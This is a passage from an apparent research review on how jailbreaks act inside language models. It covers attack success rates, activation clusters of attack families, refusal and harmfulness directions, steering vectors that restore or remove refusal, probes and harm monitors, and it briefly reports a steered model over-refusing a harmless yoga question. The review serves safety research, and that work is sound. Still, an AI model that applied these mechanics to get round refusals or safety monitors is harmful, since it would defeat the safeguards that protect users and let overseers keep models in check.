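| PAP (one persuasive rewording) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play | 0.2 | 0.04 | not tested |

Franco attacked every request on the list and divided the number of successes by the number of attempts, so these figures measure how often an attack works, which a MAP-Elites cell cannot do. The persuasion row is the clearest case, because each request got only one rewording and the attacker couldn't pick the best of several.

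On this grid, the models' failures are rare overall but concentrated in certain categories. Persuasion worked on 7.6% of all requests to Fable 5.1, but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. The categories with the most failures also differ between models. Opus 4.8 failed most often on child safety, and it also failed on technical requests such as exploit development, where both Fable models had failure rates close to zero. Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation. Fable 5.1's results may differ partly because Franco tested it with a newer attacking model.

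## Whether attack families cluster in a model's activations

The grid maps place prompts by features that a researcher chose, but researchers can also map prompts by the activations they produce in the model. Several studies have plotted jailbreaks this way and found that prompts from the same attack family lie close together. Each cluster may be a failure region, which would give developers a list of regions to close, or its prompts may be close together just because they look alike. Most of the published plots don't distinguish the two cases.

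### Reading an activation

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, often 32 or 40. After each layer, every token has a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called its activation. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. In chat models, the user's message usually ends with a fixed marker, and many researchers record the activation there, at the last instruction token. Because the marker is the same for every prompt, differences between the recorded activations come from the text before it.

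Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, the founding study of jailbreak clusters, added a subtraction. They recorded the activation for a harmful request with the jailbreak and again without it, and took the difference:

Δa = a(with jailbreak) − a(without jailbreak).

This removes much of what the topic of the request contributes and leaves the effect of the attack.

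### What the plots preserve and distort

To plot these vectors, researchers have to reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three. Principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind RACC's directions, projects the points onto the two or three directions along which they vary most. Projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the original space. But groups that overlap in the plot may be well separated in a direction that the plot leaves out. The directions with the most variation also need not be the ones that matter for safety, since both axes could easily reflect prompt length or language.

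The other common method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. For each point i, it converts the distance d to every other point j into a probability that j is a neighbour of i:

P(j | i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then arranges the points on the page so that their distances there give similar probabilities.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the resulting plot says little about how strongly the data cluster. Suppose we add the same constant C to every squared distance. Each term in the fraction gains the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the plot stays the same. But the clusters in the data have become much weaker. A standard measure of their strength is the silhouette score,

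(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 3, the score is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 and 3 into 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04, with no change in the plot.

Points in the same cluster of such a plot are at least slightly nearer to each other than to the rest in the original data, but the plot doesn't show whether the difference is large or tiny. Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as very far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant points in the nearest cluster. This is a problem for jailbreak research, where an unusual prompt far from everything else may be the most interesting one.

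### Twenty-five kinds of jailbreak

Ball and colleagues combined 352 harmful requests with 25 kinds of jailbreak. Most of the jailbreaks came from Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken*, excluding those that use Base64 or several turns. They added others, including Italian translation, requests split into pieces, and optimised suffixes. They tested Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, which are now old and were never very resistant. Two judge models scored each reply, and the higher score counted, which favours the attacker.

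The main analysis included only the 12 to 14 kinds of attack that worked best on each model. Success rates still varied widely among these. On Vicuna 13B, they ranged from 26%, for an attack requiring a reply in a rigid data format, to 97%, for a persona attack.

PCA plots of Δa at a middle layer showed one cluster for each kind of jailbreak. On the two Vicuna models, related kinds also lay near each other: those that impose style rules, those that use an evil persona, and those that hide the request among creative writing tasks. This larger grouping was weaker on Qwen and MPT. The optimised suffixes also formed a cluster, although each request had a different gibberish string. Ball and colleagues describe the clusters from the plots and do not report a silhouette score or similar measure.

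They then averaged Δa over all requests to get one vector for each kind of jailbreak. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to 0. The jailbreak vectors all had positive similarities, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The vectors for attacks that ask for an encyclopedia article were somewhat less similar to the rest.

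Attack families can form separate clusters even when their vectors are similar. Suppose each family's vector is the sum of a part common to all families and a part specific to that family, all these parts are orthogonal, and the vectors are equally long. The cosine between two families' vectors then equals the common part's share of the squared length. A cosine of 0.5 means that, measured by squared length, half of an attack's effect on the activation is common to all families, while the other half is specific to its own family and gives it a separate cluster.

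#### The steering test

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful prompts from each family, none of them used to build the vectors. They reran these prompts while subtracting one family's vector from the model's activations at every token. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length instead. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still worked, averaged over all the families. The Italian row is an average of their detailed results, which don't include the Italian vector for MPT.

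| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Rules of style | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Machiavellian persona | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Encyclopedia article with title | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Italian translation | 36.2 | 15.4 | 4.2 | – |
| Random | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Every vector from an effective attack left at most 14% of the jailbreaks working on each model. The suffix vector, which comes from meaningless strings, blocked every persona and style attack it was tested on in the two larger models. The random vector also blocked 29% to 43% of the prompts, depending on the model, but sometimes by damaging the model's output. One of the zeros in the random results came from a model that printed only a line break.

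The vectors also work in reverse. With a vector added to its activations for plain harmful requests, Vicuna 13B complied with 34% to 83% of the requests, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random vector. For Qwen, the range was 27% to 93%, compared with zero for a random vector. This is the stronger result, because damage to the model might stop a harmful answer but is unlikely to produce one.

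In the simple model above, subtracting one family's vector from another family's prompt cancels the common part and leaves both private parts in place. If that restores the refusal, the common part makes the attack work. The clusters in the plots come from the private parts, so in that case they would reflect what each attack looks like and have little to do with why it succeeds.

Translation into Italian is a poor attack on these models, succeeding on 4% of requests to Vicuna 13B, 12% to Vicuna 7B and 1% to Qwen, yet its vector still blocked most of the successful jailbreaks. So a vector can block jailbreaks even if it comes from prompts that rarely work. The part the vectors have in common may partly encode something mundane, such as the difference between a bare English question and anything else. This can't be the whole explanation on Vicuna 13B, where the Italian vector was clearly weaker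 than the others, but on Vicuna 7B it did almost as well as the weakest vector from an effective attack. The steering test also used only jailbroken requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have scored perfectly.

#### Does the model still register harm?

Ball and colleagues also examined why the attacks work. They had a chatbot rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording and sentence structure, and used the average difference in activations between the two as a "harmfulness" direction. With a successful jailbreak, the activation at the end of the instruction usually pointed less along this direction than it did for the plain request. The effect was strongest on Vicuna 13B and much weaker on MPT.

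Attacks that caused larger drops didn't consistently succeed more often. Hiding the request among writing tasks caused some of the largest drops, but one such attack worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while a persona attack on Qwen caused a small drop and worked on 97%. A prompt's position along this one direction is therefore a poor predictor of whether it lies in the failure set. Ball and colleagues conclude that attacks may have ways to succeed other than lowering the apparent harm.

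### Later plots disagree

Xu and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of successful prompts from their benchmark at two depths. In layer 5, each attack formed its own cluster. In layer 30, the benign prompts formed a tight group and the jailbreaks lay together elsewhere. They take this as a sign that the model represents benign and jailbreak prompts in fundamentally different ways, which might help detect jailbreaks. However, the width of a gap in a t-SNE plot doesn't show how different two groups are. And if the benign prompts were ordinary questions, the gap might reflect how elaborate the prompts were rather than whether they were harmful.

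Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, found a much less orderly arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B. Their PCA and t-SNE plots show seven attack families spread over several regions. Some families overlap with each other, and some with harmless prompts, including harmless questions that contain alarming words. The layout changed with the harmless prompts used for comparison, but no version had all the jailbreaks in one region.

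Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the papers measured. Dang and colleagues measured the change that a single layer makes to the activation, rather than the activation at the end of the prompt. They averaged this change over up to the first eight steps of writing the reply and scaled the result to a fixed length. They also omitted the usual chat formatting from the prompts. Vectors from the start of a reply depend on whether the model is refusing, and in the paper's tests, how often it refused varied widely by family. The undefended model blocked none of the cipher attacks but 61% of a mixed set of older jailbreaks. Some of the spread between families may therefore reflect how often their attacks failed.

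The scattered pattern also suits the paper's purpose, which is to introduce a defence that needs no fixed direction or region. But Dang and colleagues call the plots qualitative and say they don't settle whether a shared safety direction exists in the original space.

#### Sample size

Some of the conflict may be noise from small samples. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) repeated two earlier PCA analyses of this kind with more data. In the first analysis, with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from benign prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. After the number of harmful and benign prompts was raised to 5,000, a straight line no longer separated them, and half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts. In the second, jailbreaks were close to benign prompts with 60 examples per type, but away from both harmful and benign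 prompts with 500.

In their own analysis, Gao and colleagues used 32,507 prompts, seven attacks and one model, Vicuna-7B. They plotted the last token's activation with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances between points. Plain harmful requests formed a compact region, and more than 60% of successful jailbreaks lay outside it at every layer. The researchers call the edge of this region the safety boundary. On this account, the failures surround a region of refusals, which differs from all three pictures at the start of this report.

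They tested the idea by pushing the activations of harmful requests in random directions. With no push, the model's defence held more than 99% of the time. It weakened as the push grew, and dropped sharply over a narrow range of distances. That fits a closed boundary, but a large enough push in any direction will also disrupt a model in other ways. In the Ball study, adding random vectors to plain harmful requests produced compliance in at most 19% of cases on any model.

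Studies also disagree about which way jailbreaks move between layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared 150 prompts of each type in Llama-2-7B. Successful jailbreaks began between the harmful and harmless groups in layer 5 and moved towards the harmful group by layer 15. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues described nearly the opposite path, a gradual move from harmful towards harmless. Gao and colleagues found jailbreaks outside the harmful region from the lowest layers onwards. The studies used different methods, so each may be right about its own case, but none of these paths can be assumed to hold in general.

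### Prompts from one template cluster anyway

Most attack families use a template, a fixed block of text into which the attacker inserts the request. Two prompts from the same template share most of their words and have similar lengths and layouts, so any model will give them similar activations, whether it refuses or complies.

The subtraction in the Ball study makes this problem worse. When an attack uses a fixed template, removing the plain request's activation leaves mainly the effect of that template, so we should expect Δa to cluster by attack. The optimised suffixes are better evidence because they differ from request to request, but they still share a format, a run of gibberish just before the end of the prompt.

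In the plots, clustering doesn't seem to depend on whether an attack succeeds. Ball and colleagues chose which kinds of jailbreak to plot by their success rates, but apparently included every request, successful or not. The data-format attack on Vicuna 13B failed on 74% of requests and still appears as a single cluster.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* how well format alone can separate malicious requests from benign ones. They trained simple classifiers on last-token activations to tell the two apart. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but a basic word-counting method that didn't use the model's activations usually scored above 95%.

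GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless questions as malicious, depending on the model and dataset. Rephrasing the questions reduced the error rate to between 0% and 17%. The classifiers had mostly learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests in test sets.

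This shows that when two groups of prompts differ in both harm and phrasing, phrasing can account for most of the separation, though activations may still contain information about harm. The groups in jailbreak plots differ far more than these do. In Gao and colleagues' data, every successful prompt has attack text wrapped around it or added to it and every refused prompt is a plain request, so the gap between them could come from the attack text, the outcome or both.

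### Comparing success and failure within one family

One way to separate the two is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same attack. For each attack, Xu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the mean activations of successful and failed prompts at every layer. The similarity fluctuated in early layers and fell sharply at the last layer. For some attacks, such as the cipher, the means diverged suddenly near the output, while for translation and mutated templates they diverged gradually from the middle layers on.

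The drop at the last layer is less informative than it looks, because that layer determines the next token, and a reply that begins with an apology needs a different vector from one that begins by agreeing. A difference in earlier layers would be more interesting, but it could also come from the topics of the requests, since an attack may succeed mainly on milder topics.

Jennifer Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, measured distances between individual points in the original activation space. She tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 800 harmful requests, each with its own optimised suffix. The model refused 752 and complied with 47. For each reply, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens, then measured the mean distance from that average to the five nearest refusals and to the five nearest compliant replies.

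Refusals were at a mean distance of 1.33 from other refusals, while harmful replies were about as far from other harmful replies (2.98) as from refusals (2.91). In this family, the failed attacks formed a compact cluster and the successful ones were scattered. The difference in sample size exaggerates this contrast, though. The reference set had 526 refusals but only 33 harmful replies, and the five nearest of 33 points will usually be further away than the five nearest of 526. Drawing 33 refusals at random would have made the comparison fair.

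The two classes are still distinguishable. A detector based on the difference between the two distances ranked a harmful reply above a refusal 96% of the time. As a yes-or-no test, it was right in 88% of cases, but always guessing "refusal" would have been right in 94%. A more basic limit is that by the eighth token the model has usually begun to refuse or comply, so these activations partly reflect an outcome already visible in the text. Xu had tried working from the prompts alone but stopped because prompt format could be mistaken for geometry.

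*CodeMimicry* (2026) compared 50 successful prompts, 50 failed prompts and a set of benign prompts on Llama-3-8B, all in the same format. From layer 16 onward, the failed prompts formed an isolated cluster, while the successful ones lay near the benign prompts. This result agrees with Xu's in one respect, that refusals form the compact group, but it is based on t-SNE and PCA plots.

### What a fair test needs

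A test of whether a cluster is a failure region has to include failed attempts from the same attack family. Without them, the test can't distinguish a cluster of successful prompts from a cluster of prompts that share a template. The test also needs harmless requests in the same template, such as a request for a heart-shaped cake inside a role-play attack. If those land in the same place, the location reflects the template and is not evidence of danger. Finally, the test has to measure distances in the original activation space and use plots only as illustration.

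The successful and failed prompts should also concern the same requests, so that topic can't explain the difference, and the activation should come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

Much of the material already exists for testing whether clusters reflect an attack's template or its success. Ball and colleagues' 25 kinds of jailbreak include three of the near-copies from *Jailbroken*, which leave out a working attack's key feature. On Vicuna 13B, forbidding the usual phrases of refusal succeeded on 84% of requests, and inverting those instructions on 5%. Demanding a gleeful opening succeeded on 66%, and demanding a plain greeting on 8%. Hiding the request among distracting tasks succeeded on 79%, and a version that cancels the distraction on 7%. The main plots omit the near-copies because they worked too rarely. Clusters that separated the near-copies from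 the attacks they imitate would have something to do with success, whereas clusters that grouped them together would follow the template.

Xu and colleagues' data include even more closely matched pairs of successful and failed prompts. ReNeLLM's ten prompts for a single question often split almost evenly between success and failure. These prompts use the same attack and make the same request, differing only in wording.

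With such data, one can find the nearest neighbours of each successful prompt within its family and calculate what share of them also succeed. If the family succeeds on 26% of requests and the share among neighbours is well above 26%, the family contains a failure region. If the share stays near 26%, the successes are scattered through a cluster of similar prompts.

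## Whether different attacks share one internal mechanism

Attacks whose prompts form separate clusters may still all work by weakening the same internal signal, or each may work in its own way. Good evidence supports both views. The findings conflict partly because some experiments measure the average effect of attacks on a model, while others test what distinguishes successful prompts from failed ones.

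### The refusal direction

The simplest shared mechanism would be a single direction in activation space that controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the fixed tokens that follow the user's message, and took the difference between the averages:

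r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for r. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. To test it, they removed the part of every activation x that lies along this direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and now largely stopped refusing them. Adding r had the opposite effect, so that models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

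Removing the direction did not always disable refusal. After its removal, Llama-2 70B fulfilled 63% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 4% with its default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines. The Qwen models showed no comparable drop. Something besides this direction can apparently still produce a refusal in Llama-2.

Arditi and colleagues had little evidence that jailbreaks work through the refusal direction, because they tested only one optimised suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Activations for harmful requests pointed strongly along this direction, even with a random suffix added. With the working suffix, the activations resembled those for harmless requests. The attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.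 Arditi and colleagues add that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it may be harm or danger instead of refusal.

### Movement towards accepted prompts

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) compares three attacks: GCG, which optimises a suffix; AutoDAN, which evolves a whole prompt; and PAIR. It defines the acceptance direction as the line from the average activation of 100 harmful requests to that of 100 harmless ones. The table gives the average distance remaining between each group of prompts and the harmless requests along this line. A lower number means the prompts look more like requests the model accepts.

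| Model | Plain harmful | GCG, failed | GCG, successful | AutoDAN, failed | AutoDAN, successful | PAIR, failed | PAIR, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 74.9 | 46.1 | 37.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 44.7 | 35.1 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.5 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 61.0 | 43.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |

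In 11 of 12 comparisons between prompts from the same attack, the successful prompts are closer to the harmless requests than the failed ones are. The exception is PAIR on Gemma-7B, whose activations hardly separated harmful from harmless requests. Lin and colleagues also altered GCG so that its search favoured movement in the acceptance direction, and its success rate against Llama-2-13B rose from 26% to 62%. This suggests that moving in that direction helps cause an attack to succeed.

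On all four models, PAIR's failed prompts are closer to the harmless requests than GCG's and AutoDAN's successful prompts are, so no single cut-off along the line could separate successes from failures for all three attacks. PAIR writes fluent prose, which may make its prompts resemble ordinary requests whether or not they work. The measurements also come from the last layer, where the activation partly reflects whether the model is about to begin a refusal.

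Ball and colleagues' steering results are stronger evidence for a shared mechanism, since subtracting one family's vector blocked most successful attacks from other families.

### More than one direction for refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing two averages. They looked for vectors that make a model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added, with little effect on anything else. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such vectors. A cone consists of all the combinations

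λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

where the b's are at right angles to one another. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though some directions in the larger cones controlled refusal poorly.

A model can have several directions that control refusal without having a separate mechanism for each. Two directions at right angles can feed into the same later computation, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one weakened the other in later layers. They used a stricter criterion, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that controlled refusal and closely met this criterion. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once made the model comply with more harmful requests, and removing four or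 more worked better than removing the single direction given by the difference between average activations.

Ordinary jailbreaks may not use these extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes to weaken one of them, and the suffixes succeeded 36% of the time. Text can therefore influence the direction. But they also optimized the suffixes for agreeable replies in the usual way, so some of the successes may not come from weakening it.

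Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of requests, including requests for help with crime, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, close to what Ball and colleagues found for attack families. Yet adding any of the directions made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, with one leading to moral objections and another to short expressions of confusion.

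The similarity of the effects is less striking because the main results come from very strong interventions. At the chosen strength, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of all requests under every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, although some directions took effect more gradually.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

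A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal, which appear at different tokens. Harmful requests group together at the last token of the request, even if the model goes on to answer them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that follow the request, requests group by whether the model will refuse them.

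The best evidence for this separation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* is an experiment that follows each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the model's answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, although the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

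An attack could either make a request look harmless to the model or suppress the refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found weaker refusal signals for jailbreaks overall, but some kinds left the harmfulness signal high. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing one signal or the other before the model starts to reply. It places different classes of attack in separate regions of a plane whose axes are harmfulness and refusal. If this holds up, at least two mechanisms produce the failures, though far fewer than the number of attack families.

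The separation varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions of GPT-OSS were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.16. But refusal depended specifically on harmfulness in only two of the four models tested. It followed broad moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth was unclear. When the study repeated the test with the added question, the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers from Qwen2.5-14B, but an apparent effect on Llama-3.1-8B did not reappear in a comparison with random directions of the same length.

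If the harmfulness signal survives attacks that suppress refusal, a monitor that reads it should catch attacks that the model misses. Zhao and colleagues' monitor caught 75% of persuasion attacks on Qwen2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors with refusals across 15 models at the same false-alarm rate and found that the monitors did no better. The surviving signal may therefore be less useful than the first results suggested.

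### Seven attacks and two attention heads

Circuit studies look for the parts of a network that carry out a behaviour. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) measured how strongly each component pushes the next word towards a refusal, such as "Sorry", or towards agreement, such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The same two heads were the most important in Vicuna-7B, a further-trained version of Llama.

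He and colleagues then ran seven attacks on five models. In the table, a value of 1 means normal activity, which is measured on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B, agreement | Llama-2-7B, refusal | Vicuna-7B, agreement | Vicuna-7B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
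| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. Agreement does strengthen in all 35 combinations of attack and model, though the change is tiny for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B. But the claim about refusal fails in eight of them, where the refusal head keeps at least 98% of its normal activity.

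The attacks also change the balance in different ways. On Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR activate the agreement head while leaving the refusal head fully active, whereas GPTFuzzer suppresses the refusal head and barely affects the agreement head. But on Vicuna-7B, GPTFuzzer leaves the refusal head fully active, so the same attack can affect these heads differently even in two closely related models.

These heads are late in the network, and the method selects them for their effect on a single word. An attack may change how the model represents the request many layers earlier, with the heads only passing on the result. Comparing head activity under two attacks therefore may not show whether they share a cause.

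Studies of PAIR on Llama-2-7B give mixed evidence that attacks move prompts towards those the model accepts. Classifiers trained by He and colleagues placed PAIR's prompts among harmful requests in the final layers. Lin and colleagues found that, of the three attacks, PAIR produced the prompts closest to harmless requests. The two teams used different reference prompts, so their "harmful" and "harmless" directions may not match.

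Newer models also differ in how attacks change the start of a reply. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the likely openings of a reply before and after an attack, pooling nine kinds of attack. On Gemma 4, 76% of the high-risk openings were not among the likely openings for the plain request. On Qwen 3.8, 57% were already likely for the plain request but became high-risk only in the context of the attack. The comparison uses outputs, not activations, so it can't identify an internal mechanism, but it suggests that a defence built around the openings seen on one model may work badly on another.

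### Predicting which attacks succeed

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that attacks work through more than one internal mechanism. It tests whether the activations that predict success for some attacks also predict success for an attack left out of the training data.

The dataset has 10,800 prompts, made up of 300 harmful requests in their plain form and under each of 35 attacks. Kirch and colleagues ran all of them on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies. The median attack succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model. The best attack's success rate ranged from 14% on Llama 3.2 3B to over 90% on Ministral.

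They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether a prompt would succeed. The input was the activation of the last prompt token, averaged over all layers, so the probes saw nothing of the reply. A linear probe calculates

predicted chance of success = sigmoid(w · x + w₀),

where x is the activation, w is a learned list of weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The non-linear probes were a network with one hidden layer of eight units and a small transformer, and could also learn curved boundaries. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

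When the training data included every attack, the probes were right on more than 80% of new prompts for the two Llama models and Ministral, and on at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was mostly below 70%, and for many attacks it was worse than guessing. This was true of both linear and non-linear probes. The exception was Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. Its probes were consistently more accurate on the held-out attacks.

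They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of prompts. They also acknowledge that a universal feature may exist that their probes couldn't detect.

#### What the probes may have learned

A probe's accuracy on known attacks may come partly from recognising which attack was used. If one persona attack usually works and a spelling trick almost never does, a probe can score well by telling the two apart, without learning why a particular prompt succeeds. Model activations do contain information for this. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that activations separate jailbreaks from benign prompts in eight models, including base models without instruction training and models altered to stop refusing.

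A probe that relies on recognising attacks has no such information about a new one. It may predict success every time because the unfamiliar format resembles a successful attack, or failure every time because it resembles an unsuccessful one. If the new attack's results were unevenly split, either pattern could give an accuracy below 50% or, by luck, a high one. Such luck may help explain the high accuracy on Ministral. If the held-out attacks worked on most requests and the test sets kept that imbalance, always predicting success would have been right most of the time.

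The small number of successful attacks adds to the uncertainty. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on 42 of 300 requests (14%), and other attacks produced even fewer successes for training the probes.

#### Changing behaviour with the probes

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. They pushed activations towards whatever a probe associated with attack success or failure, and kept only settings that barely affected scores on a test of general knowledge. In the largest case, pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful replies. Pushing towards failure reduced the rate, and the non-linear network reduced it more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. The network also generally had larger effects than the linear probe, which suggests that a linear function describes the relevant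 features poorly.

These interventions show that the probes picked up something that affects refusal, and that their predictions did not depend only on format. Probes trained mostly on attacks could also change the answers to plain requests, which made up only one in 36 of the prompts in the dataset. This is easier to explain if attacks and plain requests share part of a mechanism.

### A common part and a specific part

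The two bodies of evidence are compatible if every attack has a shared effect as well as its own, as in the simple model of Ball and colleagues' clusters. Write the average shift that attack family i causes in the activations as

Δᵢ = c + sᵢ,

where c is common to all families and sᵢ is specific to one. If these parts are all at right angles and every shift has length L, the only product left in Δᵢ · Δⱼ is c · c, so the cosine is the common share of the squared length:

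cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) = |c|² / L².

At a cosine of 0.5, half of the squared length is common, so the common part and the remainder are equally long. Most of Ball and colleagues' attack families had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, which would make 40% to 60% of the squared length common.

Steering can then work across families, because subtracting one family's shift from another family's prompt removes c.

A probe of success can't rely on the presence of the common part c alone, because c is present on average in all the families, including in prompts that fail. The strength of c might show which prompts succeed, since Lin and colleagues found that successful prompts had usually moved further than failed ones. But a linear probe's score for a prompt from a new family k also includes the term w · sₖ, which the training data doesn't constrain. If this term is large, it can push nearly all of the family's prompts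 to the same side of the cut-off, and the probe then fails even if the strength of c still separates successes from failures within the family. PAIR on Llama-2-7B may be an example. Its successful prompts had moved further than its failed ones, but even the failed ones had moved further than the successful prompts of GCG and AutoDAN.

This decomposition is an interpretation, and none of these studies tested it on attacks. The closest check comes from Joad and colleagues, whose 11 refusal directions have similar cosines. They removed each direction in turn, and then a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets of requests. The table gives the percentage of refused requests that the models no longer refused after each removal.

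| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single direction | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single direction | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Mixture | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The decomposition predicts this pattern. With cosines of 0.5, removing a single direction deletes only half of the common part. In an average of 11 directions, the specific parts largely cancel, so the common part makes up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/11), or about 92%, of the average's squared length. Removing the average would therefore delete about 92% of the common part. Adding any one direction strongly enough also adds a large amount of the common part, which would explain why all 11 worked well when added.

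The match is encouraging, but it concerns types of refusal rather than attack families. Some of the single-direction figures are also surprisingly low. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for general safety requests from Gemma in this test, the model stopped refusing only 1.8% of the requests it had refused before. Yet Arditi and colleagues largely disabled refusal with one direction, and Joad and colleagues themselves say that refusals on safety requests collapsed when they removed the direction for such requests.

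The algebra also doesn't establish cause, and the common part may encode something as mundane as prompt length. A component with half of the squared length doesn't necessarily have half of the effect. Wollschläger and colleagues' results show that vectors at right angles in one layer can interact in later ones, so sᵢ may also influence refusal.

### How to test the decomposition

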